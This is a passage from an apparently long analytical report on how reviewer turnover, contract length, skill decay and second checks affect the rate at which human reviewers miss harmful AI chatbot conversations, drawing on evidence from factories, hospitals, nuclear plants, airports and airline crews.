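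But the analysis covers only skills that involve movement, such as putting a golf ball or inserting a breathing tube. Tatel left out tasks that people perform purely in words or by recognising the right answer, and most of a reviewer's work is of that kind. Reviewers may well lose their skills faster than these figures suggest. When Tatel repeated the 1998 analysis on movement skills alone, using studies from the same era, the loss of accuracy within a week was 0.13 standard deviations instead of 1.01. One reason could be that people forget facts and rules faster than practised movements, though the two sets of studies also differed in other ways.

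Other findings in the dissertation are more encouraging. People kept up their accuracy better on real-world tasks than on laboratory tasks, and better on complex tasks than on simple ones, at least on some measures. Occasional practice or retesting also slowed the loss of accuracy. People relearn a skill in far fewer attempts than they first needed, though this helps a returning reviewer more than it helps the people whose conversations they review first. Relearning complicates the research, because people can relearn during a test that allows several attempts. In 378 of the 1,352 results that Tatel collected, people did better after the break than before it. He suspects that his estimates of skill loss are too low.

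Reviewers can also go without using a skill while they are still in the job. In a queue where one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a full-time reviewer sees about two harmful ones a week. If one in 50 of those concerns a biological weapon, for example, the reviewer sees such a conversation about once every 25 weeks. That gap is close to the 6.5 months in which people lose half of their gains in accuracy at movement skills. Staying in the job longer will do little for this part of the work unless reviewers get practice cases.

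### How contract length sets the share of novices

Suppose a vendor keeps its team at a constant size and replaces every leaver at once. Suppose too that everyone is equally likely to leave at any moment, whatever their tenure, and call the yearly turnover T, so that 120 per cent is 1.2. A post has a novice in it today, meaning somebody with under three months' tenure, only if it changed hands in the past three months. The chance that a post has not changed hands in a quarter of a year is e^(−T/4), so the share of novices is

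1 − e^(−T/4)

This gives 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26 per cent, at 120 per cent turnover, and 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 5 per cent, at 20 per cent turnover.

Under six-month contracts, everybody leaves on a fixed date, including people who have just become good at the job. If start dates are evenly spread, 50 per cent of staff are always in the first half of their contract and so count as novices. Yearly turnover is then 200 per cent. If people left at random at that rate, only 39 per cent would be novices, because some would stay for years.

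If novices miss 30 per cent of harmful conversations and experienced reviewers miss 10 per cent, the average miss rate is 10 per cent plus 20 percentage points times the share of novices. The table applies this formula to a queue with 50 harmful conversations a day, and adds a vendor that renews half of its six-month contracts once.

| Staffing pattern | Share of novices | Average miss rate | Harmful conversations missed per year |
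|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended jobs, 20% turnover | 5% | 11% | 2,000 |
| Open-ended jobs, 120% turnover | 26% | 15% | 2,770 |
| Six-month contracts, half renewed once | 33% | 17% | 3,040 |
| Six-month contracts, none renewed | 50% | 20% | 3,650 |
| Three-month contracts | 100% | 30% | 5,480 |

Reviewers on six-month contracts let through about 1,650 more harmful conversations a year than the same number of reviewers in open-ended jobs with 20 per cent turnover, working to the same guidelines. Renewing contracts helps because it lengthens the average stay. If half the reviewers sign a second contract, the average stay is nine months, three of them as a novice.

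The two miss rates are illustrative, and the results depend heavily on the gap between them. If novices missed 15 per cent instead of 30, the average miss rate would be 12.5 per cent with six-month contracts and 10.2 per cent with 20 per cent turnover, a difference that would hardly justify rewriting a contract. The gap would be narrow if most recruits had done the same work for another vendor, or if supervisors gave them only easy cases. Frequent changes to the guidelines would also narrow it by raising the veterans' miss rate. The gap would be wide for subjects that take months to learn, such as the slang of a particular extremist group.

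Newcomers may also flag too much. A nervous recruit who flags everything doubtful misses little harm but raises many false alarms, and the client would notice the extra work of checking them. The formula also assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave, which is doubtful. In many jobs people are most likely to leave in the first weeks, so a few posts change hands repeatedly while the rest of the staff stay. The same yearly turnover would then produce fewer novices than the formula gives.

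### New workers and injuries in Italy

Studies of turnover in hospitals and airports deal with errors more directly, but Italian injury records separate time in the current job from earlier experience, which matters for people who go from one contract to the next. In *Job tenure and work injuries*, Bena, Giraudo and colleagues (2013) linked a 1 per cent sample of the national social security archive to workers' compensation claims. They followed 58,271 men in manual jobs or apprenticeships who started new contracts between 1998 and 2003 and had 10,260 injuries that kept them off work for more than three days.

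In their first six months in a job, the men had 10.2 injuries per 100 years of work. The rate fell to 9.0 in the second half-year, 7.9 in the second year and 7.2 after that. The early months were more dangerous at every age. After adjusting for industry, firm size, region, country of birth and previous experience, Bena and colleagues found that men of 30 or under were 41 per cent more likely to get injured in their first six months than after two years, compared with 22 per cent for men over 40.

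Adjusting for previous experience in the same industry hardly changed these figures, so part of what people learn seems to be specific to the workplace. Newcomers with more than five years in the industry still had fewer injuries in their first six months (7.6 per 100 years of work) than newcomers with less than one year (12.4). The experienced newcomers also had slightly fewer injuries than men who had started with under a year's experience and had been in the same job for over two years (8.1). If reviewing is similar, a vendor can avoid much of the risk of a short contract by hiring people who have reviewed for others.

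Men with no earlier job on record had fewer injuries than men with a little experience, so the figures do not show that each year of experience brings a steady gain in safety. Perhaps employers gave beginners the safer tasks. Some of the men with no recorded job may also have worked before, because the archive leaves out public employment and most farming, and the "less than one year" group includes people who had only just switched industries.

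Injury rates depend on how dangerous the work is as well as on how well people do it, so they can't be read as error rates. An injured worker also learns of the mistake immediately, unlike most reviewers, so new reviewers may improve more slowly than new building workers. People leave jobs after accidents, so the men still there after two years were partly those who had avoided them.

Injury records are also incomplete. In *Considering Work Arrangement as an “Exposure” in Occupational Health Research and Practice*, O'Connor, Peckham and Seixas (2020) review earlier research and argue that temporary and contracted workers may get less training, may miss safety information that colleagues pass on informally, and are less likely to report injuries. Under-reporting would make newcomers in the Italian figures look safer than they were. O'Connor and colleagues also say that firms tend to give temporary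 workers more dangerous jobs, which would raise their injury rate even if they made no more mistakes than anyone else. Bena and colleagues had to exclude men from temporary work agencies, the workers most like a vendor's reviewers, because the archive recorded the agency as the employer and not the place where they worked.

The direction of the effect carries over to reviewers, and perhaps its rough size. The Italian newcomers had a rate about 42 per cent higher than men with over two years in the job, before adjustment. If new reviewers' miss rate were higher than experienced reviewers' by the same proportion, they would miss about 14 per cent of harmful conversations instead of 30, and six-month contracts would raise the average miss rate from 10 per cent to 12.

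### Requalification in US nuclear plants

Reactor operators are an extreme case of the problem of unused skill, since most of them will never see the accidents they train for. The US government therefore requires them to requalify, which means repeating their training and passing tests to keep doing the job. *Subpart F—Licenses*, in the official online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires each plant to run a requalification programme of at most two years and to start the next one promptly when it ends.

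The programme combines lectures with practice at the controls. The rules list 27 operations and faults, from an ordinary start-up to a break in the main steam line. Operators must practise 12 of them every year, including a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power, and the others every two years, as far as they apply to the plant. They rehearse events such as a loss of coolant on a simulator, which must behave like the plant and have similar controls. Arthur and colleagues' finding about different test conditions suggests why this resemblance matters. The programme must also cover changes to the plant and its procedures, and operators must go through all the emergency procedures on a regular schedule.

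Licensed operators at US nuclear plants take a written examination in every two-year training programme and an operating test every year. An operator who fails may have to complete more training, and prove it, before returning to licensed duties. *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspection manual, tells inspectors to check how a plant follows up a failure, for example by taking the operator off shift, retraining them and re-examining them. The plants mostly set and mark the tests, so the regulator checks the tests as well as the operators. At least two examiners review each plant's programme every two years, usually with a week on site. If the regulator loses confidence in a plant's examinations, it can give its own.

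The NRC also tracks how many operators fail. Its *Technical Basis for Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process* (2025) says that a problem affecting 20 per cent of operators goes into an inspection report, and one affecting 40 per cent leads to an extra inspection. Both thresholds rest on expert judgement, and the document says that experience has confirmed them but gives no figures.

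The rule on recent practice is probably the most useful for other industries. To stay active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under another operator's direction before taking the controls again. Those hours must include a full tour of the plant and the shift handover procedures.

These documents show what continuous training looks like when a government requires it, but they are poor evidence of how many errors it prevents. The regulator wrote them about its own system, and since every US power reactor has to follow the rules, there are no plants without requalification to compare. The system is also designed for operators who stay. A licence covers one plant and ends when the operator leaves that employer. A reviewer on a six-month contract would leave a quarter of the way through a single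 training programme.

The rule on returning to work would also need to change for reviewers. In 40 supervised hours on an ordinary queue, a reviewer would see only about two harmful conversations. Those hours would need to include many practice cases with known answers, just as a simulator includes accidents that the plant has never had.

### What AI data workers report

The best-known survey of training among American data workers is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which covers 160 workers and includes 15 long interviews. It comes from two campaigning groups, AWU-CWA and TechEquity, that want lawmakers to act on the findings. AWU-CWA, the Alphabet Workers Union, organises employees and contractors of Google's parent company and belongs to the Communications Workers of America. TechEquity campaigns on technology and work.

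Of the workers surveyed, 87 per cent said they regularly get tasks for which they are not adequately trained. More than half of those who get time estimates with their tasks said the estimates are often too short to do the work accurately. Two-thirds spend at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 per cent get paid when there are none. A nuclear plant builds training into its operators' working weeks, but a vendor that pays only for tasks has to pay extra for every hour of training.

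There is no public list of American data workers from which to draw a random sample, and people with grievances are more likely to answer a union's questions. The survey is therefore better evidence that poor training is common than that it affects 87 per cent of the workforce. It also measured how well trained people felt rather than how many mistakes they made, and experienced people sometimes feel under-trained because they know what can go wrong. The survey covers data work in general, not just safety review.

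Reporting in 2026 suggests how a project's workforce can become less experienced even when few people resign. The freelancer whom the Turkish news site bianet calls Victoria was working on a project for a leading AI laboratory when the project's workforce tripled. She described her induction as isolating, with little human guidance. Afterwards team leaders rarely answered questions about changing guidelines, and some posted notices telling workers not to message them. She left after a little over two months, so she would have counted as a novice throughout.

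In the model above, a team with 120 per cent turnover has about three experienced reviewers for each novice. If it triples overnight by hiring novices, it has about three novices for each experienced reviewer. The average miss rate rises from 15 to 25 per cent, and each experienced reviewer has far more novices to help.

The newcomers may also learn slowly. Victoria had been billing 20 hours a week, but so many people were competing for tasks that she billed only three hours over her last two weeks. If a client triples the workforce and the amount of work stays the same, each person gets about a third of the practice. At 40 cases an hour, a reviewer working 20 hours a week needs 16 weeks to review 12,800 cases, and one working a third of those hours needs 48. If Victoria's last two weeks had been typical, she would have worked about 20 hours in a quarter, while a reactor operator on eight-hour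 shifts must work 56 hours a quarter to keep a license active.

Projects also stop without warning. A consultant whom bianet calls Deniz spent two years on a team of 30 for Yandex, the Russian search company. Then all 30 received an email saying the project was over. bianet has only these two accounts, both from anonymous workers who did training work rather than safety review. But if Yandex restarts the project in a year, it will have to either rehire people whose skills have faded or train novices.

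## What staff turnover does to error rates

When a vendor replaces an experienced reviewer with a novice, the team makes more errors until the novice has learned the job. Departures also harm the team's work in ways that a newcomer's own scores don't measure. The person who leaves takes unwritten knowledge with them, the remaining staff have to rearrange their work, and the most experienced of them spend time on training instead of on cases.

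### What a departure costs the people who stay

Suppose a client's guidelines tell reviewers to flag any chatbot reply that gives dieting advice to a child. In March two reviewers disagreed about a 15-year-old rower who had asked what to eat before races. The client decided that sports nutrition was fine, but nobody updated the guidelines. A reviewer who was there in March passes such conversations, but remembers the argument and checks more carefully any that mention losing weight. Someone who arrived in June may know only the written rule and flag them all, or may hear that "sport is fine" and pass them all. When reviewers leave, the loss of this knowledge causes both misses and false alarms, mostly in disputed cases. Reviewers who work alone at home and never hear how disputes ended have much less of this knowledge to lose.

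Departures also disrupt the people who stay. They cover the leaver's cases, often by working overtime, and have to find out whom to ask about subjects the leaver used to handle. This takes attention away from their own cases, so even reviewers with years of experience may miss more. A vendor can tell this disruption from inexperience by checking whether veterans' errors increase too, since inexperience affects only newcomers' cases.

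Training time is the easiest of the three to estimate. A team of 125 reviewers with annual turnover of 120 per cent takes on 150 newcomers a year. If each newcomer needs 40 hours of an experienced colleague's time, training takes 6,000 hours a year, which is a little over three full-time jobs and less than 3 per cent of the team's working time. But if the vendor relies on ten people both to settle disputed cases and to train newcomers, each will spend about a third of the year on training.

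### Phones built after payday

The effect of departures on error rates is hard to measure because a bad manager or an impossible workload can cause both resignations and errors. In *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover*, Moon, Loyalka and colleagues (2020) got around this by studying a factory in China where many assembly workers quit just after their monthly payday. Because these resignations followed the pay calendar, a faulty batch of parts or a badly run assembly line is unlikely to explain their timing.

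The factory made a premium mobile device for a consumer technology company. Moon and colleagues traced nearly 50 million devices, made on 44 assembly lines over 40 weeks, back to the line and week of production. They then counted how many devices customers had repaired or replaced over at least the next four years. Every device had passed the factory's quality tests, so inspectors had missed any fault that came from the assembly line. On average, 5.1 per cent of a line's workers quit each week, which is more than 260 per cent a year.

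Each extra percentage point of weekly turnover on an assembly line raised device failures by between 0.74 and 0.79 per cent. Devices built in the week after payday were 10.2 per cent more likely to fail than those built in the week before it. In other weeks, lines with higher turnover produced 2 to 3 per cent more failures. In the journal version, Moon and colleagues (2022) put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars.

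These increases are relative. If reviewers miss 10 per cent of harmful conversations, a 10.2 per cent increase takes the miss rate to about 11 per cent. A vendor whose turnover rose from 20 to 120 per cent a year would lose about two more people per hundred each week. If turnover affected reviewers as much as it affected the factory's workers, that would raise a 10 per cent miss rate to about 10.15 per cent. The effect on reviewers could well be larger, because reviewing takes much longer to learn than the factory's standardised tasks.

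Payday could also affect the people who stay. If some of them go out that night and turn up tired, for example, the payday method would count the resulting faults as an effect of turnover. The method also can't separate the replacements' inexperience from the disruption to everyone else. Moon told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that a firm may be able to replace people quickly but a team is still more than the sum of its parts. That fits a line of 300 workers who depend on one another much better than it fits reviewers who work alone.

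### Nurses, doctors and deaths in English hospitals

The largest study of turnover and safety, *Nurse and doctor turnover and patient outcomes in NHS acute trusts* (Moscelli, Mello and colleagues, 2024), linked payroll records to hospital admissions and deaths at all 148 general hospital trusts in the English National Health Service from April 2010 to March 2019. A trust is an organisation that runs one or more hospitals. The records cover about 236,000 nurses, 41,800 senior doctors and 8.1 million patients a year.

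For each trust, the researchers compared the share of nurses and senior doctors who left in one month with the share of patients admitted the following month who died within 30 days. They adjusted the death rates for the patients' age, sex and other illnesses. They compared each trust only with itself within the same financial year, so a trust that was badly run all year would not distort the result. Because these patients were admitted after the staff left, their deaths could not have caused the departures.

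On average, 2.35 per cent of a trust's nurses left each month, or about 28 per cent a year. When nurse turnover was one standard deviation higher (1.21 percentage points, or about 20 more nurses leaving an average trust that month), the death rate was 0.035 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 0.024 to 0.045). The average death rate was 2.69 per cent, so this is a relative increase of 1.3 per cent. Across England it would mean about 239 more deaths a month. The corresponding increase for senior doctor turnover was 0.014 percentage points, a relative increase of about 0.5 per cent.

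The article also wrongly gives the increase for nurses as 8.89 per cent of the average death rate, because it treats the 239 deaths across the whole country as deaths per 100,000 admissions. The correct increase is 35 deaths per 100,000 admissions, on top of about 2,690. That is 1.3 per cent, which the researchers' alternative models also give.

A 1.3 per cent increase in deaths could still reflect a large increase in errors, because most patients who die in hospital die of their illness. If one death in 20 involved a staff error, and errors explained the whole increase, deaths involving errors would have to rise by 26 per cent. Nobody knows the true share, so the study can't be used to calculate an error rate, but the 1.3 per cent figure isn't evidence that turnover hardly affects people's work.

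Emergency patients accounted for the whole association. Planned admissions showed no significant change in deaths or emergency readmissions. Moscelli and colleagues attribute this to the higher risk of death among emergency patients. Another possible reason is that hospitals have more time to prepare for planned patients and can schedule them around staff shortages. If so, turnover might raise error rates more for monitors, who have to react at once, than for reviewers whose work can wait.

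Nurses may matter more than senior doctors partly because there are far more of them and they do much of the monitoring that catches a deteriorating patient. That work is a fair parallel to overseeing an AI system. Averaging turnover over the previous nine months instead of one nearly doubled its association with deaths, but over 12 months the association shrank and was no longer significant.

Moscelli and colleagues warn against reading these associations as cause and effect. Comparing a trust with itself removes the effect of problems that last all year, but not of those that last a few weeks. An outbreak of infection or a botched ward reorganisation could drive nurses out in February and harm patients in March. The payroll data are monthly and don't show whether the patients who died had lost a nurse from their own ward.

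Fewer patients died when more specialist trainee doctors left, an odd result which suggests that the study's estimates still reflect something other than turnover. The researchers suggest that teaching hospitals have more trainees and better facilities, but their method should already have removed any lasting difference between hospitals. Trainees change hospitals on compulsory rotations, which hospitals can plan for, so their turnover may do less damage, but that wouldn't explain why deaths fell. Rotations may also coincide with healthier times of year, and the study's controls for each quarter only partly remove seasonal effects.

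### When turnover helps

Across all industries, the average link between turnover and performance is weak. *Collective turnover* (Hancock, Allen and Soelberg, 2016) combined 159 studies of whole organisations or units within them. The average correlation between turnover and overall performance, based on 788 correlations from 121 of these studies, was −0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. Differences in turnover therefore account for less than a fifth of 1 per cent of the differences in performance. An earlier, smaller analysis by the same lead author, *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance*, found a correlation of −0.03.

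Turnover had a correlation of −0.22 with service quality and −0.15 with customer satisfaction. These correlations are still modest, but they are a better comparison for error rates than those with profit and sales, which depend on much besides staff. Service quality and customer satisfaction concern the work itself and are closer to what a reviewer's client cares about.

Hancock and colleagues also looked for an ideal level of turnover. They concluded that performance may follow an upside-down U, rising with a little turnover and falling with a lot. The evidence is very thin, since it comes from 35 studies and the correlation that measures the curve is 0.004. That correlation is also positive, which would normally mean that the harm levels off as turnover rises, rather than that a little turnover helps. The NHS results for senior doctors fit a levelling off, since the association with deaths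 was significant only at trusts with below-median turnover.

Turnover can help if the people who leave are worse than their replacements. *Another Look at The Relationship Between Performance and Voluntary Turnover* (1994), which pooled 55 studies of 15,138 people, found that poor performers were more likely to resign than good ones, especially where pay depended on performance. It also found some evidence that the best performers left more often than average ones. According to The Psychologist magazine, a 2013 meta-analysis by Park and Shaw found no relationship between dismissals and organisational performance, perhaps because the cost of hiring replacements cancelled the benefit of losing weak staff.

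For reviewers, whether dismissing someone reduces errors depends largely on the length of the contract. Suppose a reviewer misses 25 per cent of harmful conversations and isn't improving. The replacement, like the novices in the earlier example, misses 30 per cent for three months and 10 per cent after that. The team's total misses with and without the replacement don't even out until the end of the fourth month. Over a year, the replacement averages 15 per cent. On a three-month contract, the replacement would leave before becoming any better than the person the vendor dismissed.

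The vendor may also dismiss the wrong person. Losing a reviewer who really misses 10 per cent raises the average miss rate in that post by five percentage points over a year, whereas a correct dismissal lowers it by ten. Dismissals therefore reduce the average miss rate over a year if at least one in three is correct, but over six months two in three must be correct. Short contracts make dismissals less likely to reduce errors, and they also leave the vendor with too few test results to judge whom to dismiss.

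### Airport screeners before 2001

Airport security is the best-known case of contractors with very high turnover looking for rare dangers. From 1973, US airlines had to screen passengers and their bags, and they generally hired security companies to do it. *Aviation Security* (2000), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, describes the results shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

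From May 1998 to April 1999, turnover among screeners at 19 large airports averaged 126 per cent. It ranged from 37 per cent in Honolulu to 416 per cent in St Louis, and was 375 per cent in Atlanta. At one airport, security companies trained 993 screeners in about a year, and 142 of them still worked there at the end. GAO cites one study in which about 90 per cent of the screeners at any checkpoint had under six months' experience.

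The airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulated them, blamed screener turnover on low pay, poor benefits and daily stress. Some companies at large airports paid new screeners the minimum wage of $5.15 an hour. At one airport GAO visited, screeners started at $6.25 an hour, while workers at a fast-food restaurant in the same building started at $7.

FAA agents tested airport screeners by hiding objects such as guns in bags or on their own bodies. Screeners missed 13 per cent of the objects in 1978 and 20 per cent in 1987. The government treated results after 1997 as secret, though the FAA admitted they were unsatisfactory. Turnover rose after 1987, from about 100 per cent a year at some airports to an average of 126 per cent at 19 large airports in 1998–99. GAO gives no miss rates after 1987, so its figures can't show whether screeners missed more as turnover rose.

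GAO visited Belgium, Canada, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, where screener turnover was about 50 per cent a year or less, and in one case under 5 per cent. One of the five countries ran joint tests with the FAA, using the same objects and procedures. Its screeners detected the objects at more than twice the American rate, so the American rate must have been below 50 per cent.

Turnover was one of many differences, though. Most of the five countries trained screeners for longer, certified them individually and paid them more (about $14 an hour in Belgium). The screening companies answered to the government or the airport instead of the airlines, and only passengers with tickets could pass the checkpoint, so there were fewer people to screen. GAO could not tell which of these differences, if any, improved detection, and it did not recommend copying them.

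After the 2001 attacks, Congress moved most airport screening from private contractors to a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration. The employer, the pay, the training and people's sense of how serious the threat was all changed at once, so even a clear improvement in detection could not be credited to lower turnover.

Keeping screeners longer would also have left several of the problems GAO described unsolved. Some screeners lacked the eye for shapes that the job requires, and the FAA was still developing tests to select people who had it. Others had too little training. All of them did monotonous work, watching for something they almost never saw, and five years of it may not leave someone any more alert than five weeks. Lower turnover gives training and feedback time to work, but screeners who get neither may never become good at the job, even if they stay for years.

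To counter monotony, the FAA used threat image projection, software that occasionally put a picture of a gun or bomb on the X-ray screen and recorded whether the screener noticed. These seeded test items also kept screeners alert and gave them practice. By March 2000 the FAA had 30 machines with the software at six airports, well behind its original schedule.

The FAA's tests also show how a combined score can mislead a client. In 1999 its agents used more ordinary test objects and fewer imitation bombs, which are harder to spot, than in 1998. Detection of both kinds fell, but the combined score rose. Suppose, for illustration, that screeners found 80 per cent of ordinary objects and 40 per cent of bombs one year, and 78 and 38 per cent the next. If ordinary objects went from half of the tests to three-quarters, the combined score would rise from 60 to 68 per cent. A vendor with high staff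 turnover could hide a decline in the same way, even by accident, by adding easier test items for its newcomers.

### When the whole team goes

Resignations usually shrink a team gradually, so somebody is left who remembers how it settled disputes. A client that cancels a contract can remove everybody at once. Arends reported that on 16 April 2026 Sama announced more than 1,000 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta ended their contract. A worker whom Arends calls Grace said that Meta had emptied Sama's queues around midnight on the day in February when a Swedish newspaper, *Svenska Dagbladet*, revealed that Meta's smart glasses captured intimate footage. Meta and Sama did not respond to Arends's request for comment.

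These people mostly did training work, so the closure probably didn't leave dangerous conversations unread. Losing safety reviewers would have been serious. If a client moved a queue with 50 harmful conversations a day from a team that misses 15 per cent to a new vendor's novices, who miss 30 per cent, the new team would miss about 680 more over the first three months. The client would also lose the old team's unwritten knowledge, unless it had kept staff of its own who knew about the disputed cases.

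Moving a review queue to a new vendor would barely show up in the usual turnover statistics. The new vendor could truthfully report that nobody had left, even though everyone reviewing the queue was new to it. A client that wants to know how experienced its reviewers are should therefore count their time on its own queue, whichever firm employs them.

Covalen, which moderates content and does AI training work for Meta in Dublin, put about 400 jobs at risk in November 2025. In 2026 it began consulting staff on a second round of cuts that could affect as many as 720 people, according to *Covalen layoffs hit hundreds as Meta shifts to AI moderation*, a summary by the outsourcing news site Outsource Accelerator of a report by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Covalen confirmed the consultation but not the figure. John Bohan of the Communications Workers' Union said the scale and short notice had enraged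 many members.

During a cut like this, reviewers may judge cases for weeks without knowing whether they will keep their jobs. Some will leave early, and departures tend to spread. Hancock and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 between turnover and other workforce changes, such as transfers and dismissals, far stronger than any they found between turnover and performance. People who can easily find other work probably leave first, and they may well be the most skilled.

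Meta said in March 2026 that it planned to use advanced AI systems for moderation and rely less on outside suppliers. People will presumably have to check those systems' decisions, and the Covalen moderators have more practice at judging such cases than almost anyone. Meta may therefore lose much of the experience it needs as the work changes from moderating posts to checking the AI.

### Experts who leave and juniors who approve

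Overload can also drive reviewers to quit. Mary Tate and Haibo Yang of Victoria University of Wellington wrote *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* in 2026 after an industry panel and conversations with organisations. It describes experts who check reports, proposals and presentations that colleagues have produced with AI. A colleague can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and the expert then spends hours correcting it. Reviewers used to do about 20 per cent of the work on such a document, and now do more than 80 per cent.

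Some reviewers cope by letting things through. Others burn out and resign. Tate and Yang warn that firms may replace them with junior staff who trust AI more and approve its output quickly. Reviews would go faster, so a manager who tracked only speed might think the replacements were better. Meanwhile, firms hire fewer juniors, which leaves fewer people to become the next experts.

Tate and Yang did not count errors in their comment article, and the reviewers they discuss check their own firms' documents rather than reading conversations for harm. But a large client could use the method from the Chinese factory study to find out whether departures make its remaining reviewers less accurate. Fixed-term contracts end on dates set long in advance, much like paydays. The client could compare the remaining reviewers' miss rate on seeded test items in the weeks before and after a batch of their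 colleagues' contracts ends.

Detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10 to 11 per cent, about the size of the factory's payday effect, would take roughly 14,700 harmful test items on each side of the date. If 125 reviewers stayed and each saw four harmful test items a day, they would need about six weeks on each side. A client with 1,000 reviewers would have enough within a week.

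## Crews, second checks and shift handovers

A team of experienced people can still be new if its members have never worked together. Two experienced pilots who have just met, for example, have to learn each other's way of working during the flight. Vendors create such teams when they merge projects or move reviewers between clients.

### What colleagues learn about each other

Suppose three monitors at one desk look after a fleet of delivery robots. After a month, they all know that Amina deals with robots stuck at junctions and tells the others if she is too busy. When a robot stops at a junction and Amina says nothing, the others keep watching the rest of the fleet. A monitor on loan from another desk doesn't know this. He may take control of the robot at the same time as Amina, or leave it alone when she is at lunch because he assumes someone else is dealing with it.

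Colleagues also learn who knows what, which psychologists call transactive memory. A reviewer puzzled by Brazilian slang can quickly get an answer from a colleague who grew up in São Paulo, but only if the reviewer knows the colleague grew up there.

Juniors also find it easier to challenge a senior colleague they know, because they can guess how the senior will take it. Airlines depend on such challenges. One pilot flies while the other monitors and is supposed to point out errors before they threaten the flight. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed 37 accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which crew errors had played a part. The captain was flying in 30 of them, although captains and first officers usually take turns and each fly about half the time.

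Captains usually steer on the ground, and many keep bad-weather flights for themselves. The NTSB set aside the 22 accidents that these habits might explain, and the captain was still flying in 13 of the other 15. First officers may find it harder to correct captains than captains do to correct first officers. That may be only part of the reason, because a captain who is busy flying also has less attention left for running the flight.

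### Accidents on a crew's first day

The NTSB also looked at how long the two pilots had been flying together, but had records for fewer than half of the accidents. Where it had records, 11 of 15 accidents (73 per cent) happened on the crew's first day together, and seven of 16 (44 per cent) happened on their first flight.

Interpreting these shares requires knowing how often ordinary crews are on their first day together. The NTSB had no figure for the years of the accidents, so it asked four airlines how long their crews stayed together during one month of 1993. If a crew makes ten flights together, one flight in ten is its first. By this reasoning, between 2.8 and 10.5 per cent of the airlines' flights were a crew's first together. Only two airlines could supply the figure for first days together, which was 6.8 per cent at a major airline and 30.3 per cent at a small one.

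The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if 30.3 per cent of all flying days were first days, 11 or more of 15 accidents would fall on a first day by chance less than once in 1,000 tries. The missing records are a bigger worry, since investigators may have been more likely to note how long a crew had been together when it was the crew's first day. In the worst case, where none of the other 22 accidents happened on a first day, the share would be 11 out of 37, or 30 per cent, which is no higher than at the small airline. Crew schedules may also have changed between the accidents and 1993.

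An experiment avoids the problem of missing records. *Crew factors in flight operations. Part 3* (Foushee, Lauber and colleagues, 1986) describes how NASA researchers put 20 volunteer crews of twin-engined jets through a realistic simulator flight. To measure the effect of fatigue, the researchers compared crews who had just come off duty with crews who had rested. Only the tired crews had just been flying together. According to the NTSB's summary, the crews who had just flown together did significantly better and made fewer serious errors.

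Fatigue can't explain that result, since it should have made the familiar crews perform worse. Practice might explain some of it, because those crews had been flying for days while the rested ones were coming back from time off. Twenty crews is also a small sample. Still, the experiment and the accident records support the same conclusion, and each makes up for weaknesses in the other.

These findings probably apply to monitors who share a control room and to red teamers who attack a system together, but hardly to reviewers who work from home. Those reviewers still have colleagues of a sort if the client pays for a second person to read the same conversation.

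### How much a second check catches

If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of harmful conversations, and the second reads everything the first one passed, the pair will usually miss more than 1 per cent. The figure would be 1 per cent (10 per cent of 10 per cent) if the second reviewer were just as likely to catch a conversation the first had missed as any other harmful conversation. Usually the second reviewer is less likely to catch it, and this tendency to miss what the first checker missed is called dependence.

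Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants have estimated dependence since 1983 with a method called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), which Swain and Guttmann set out in their *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. THERP has five levels of dependence, each with its own equation. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that a single formula covers all five. If the first checker has failed, the chance that the second fails too is

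a + (1 − a) × k

Here k is the second checker's ordinary miss rate, and a is the degree of dependence, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). THERP sets a at 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high. If each reviewer ordinarily misses 10 per cent of harmful conversations and dependence is low, the second misses 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14.5 per cent of those the first missed, so the pair misses 1.45 per cent. The table repeats this calculation for every level, using the example of 50 harmful conversations a day.

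| Dependence | Second reviewer's miss rate after a first miss | Pair's miss rate | Harmful conversations missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 183 |
| Low | 14.5% | 1.45% | 265 |
| Moderate | 22.9% | 2.3% | 417 |
| High | 55% | 5.5% | 1,004 |
| Complete | 100% | 10% | 1,825 |

Reading every passed conversation again would take about 122 reviewers beyond the original 125. If the second group were independent of the first, it would prevent about 1,640 misses a year. With high dependence, which is 50 per cent in this formula, it would prevent about 820 for the same wages. The share of the benefit lost always equals the level of dependence, so 20 per cent dependence removes a fifth. Independence can matter more than skill. Two independent reviewers who each miss 20 per cent of harmful conversations together miss only 4 per cent, which is better than two reviewers who each miss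 10 per cent but have high dependence.

Having a second person read everything would also roughly double the number of false flags, from 999 a day to about 1,980. Rechecking only the flagged cases, which is the usual practice, takes far less work, but it can't catch harmful conversations that the first reviewers missed, and it creates new misses. If the second person wrongly clears 10 per cent of the 45 harmful conversations that the first reviewers flagged, the overall miss rate rises from 10 to 19 per cent.

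THERP's values for a are poorly supported. Yang and Park say that the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them when data became available, yet engineers have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park tried to revise the values using data from students who started up a simulated reactor. They estimated, for eight pairs of steps, how much failing one step raised the chance of failing another. The degree of dependence ranged from 20 to 100 per cent.

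Those estimates are too weak to replace THERP's values. In each of the eight pairs of steps, only one or two students failed both. The list also omits pairs that no student failed together, which would push the estimates up. In addition, the students were repeating their own mistakes, whereas a second reviewer repeats someone else's. The table's values are therefore best read as a range of possibilities, and a client that wants the real figure for its own reviewers will have to measure it.

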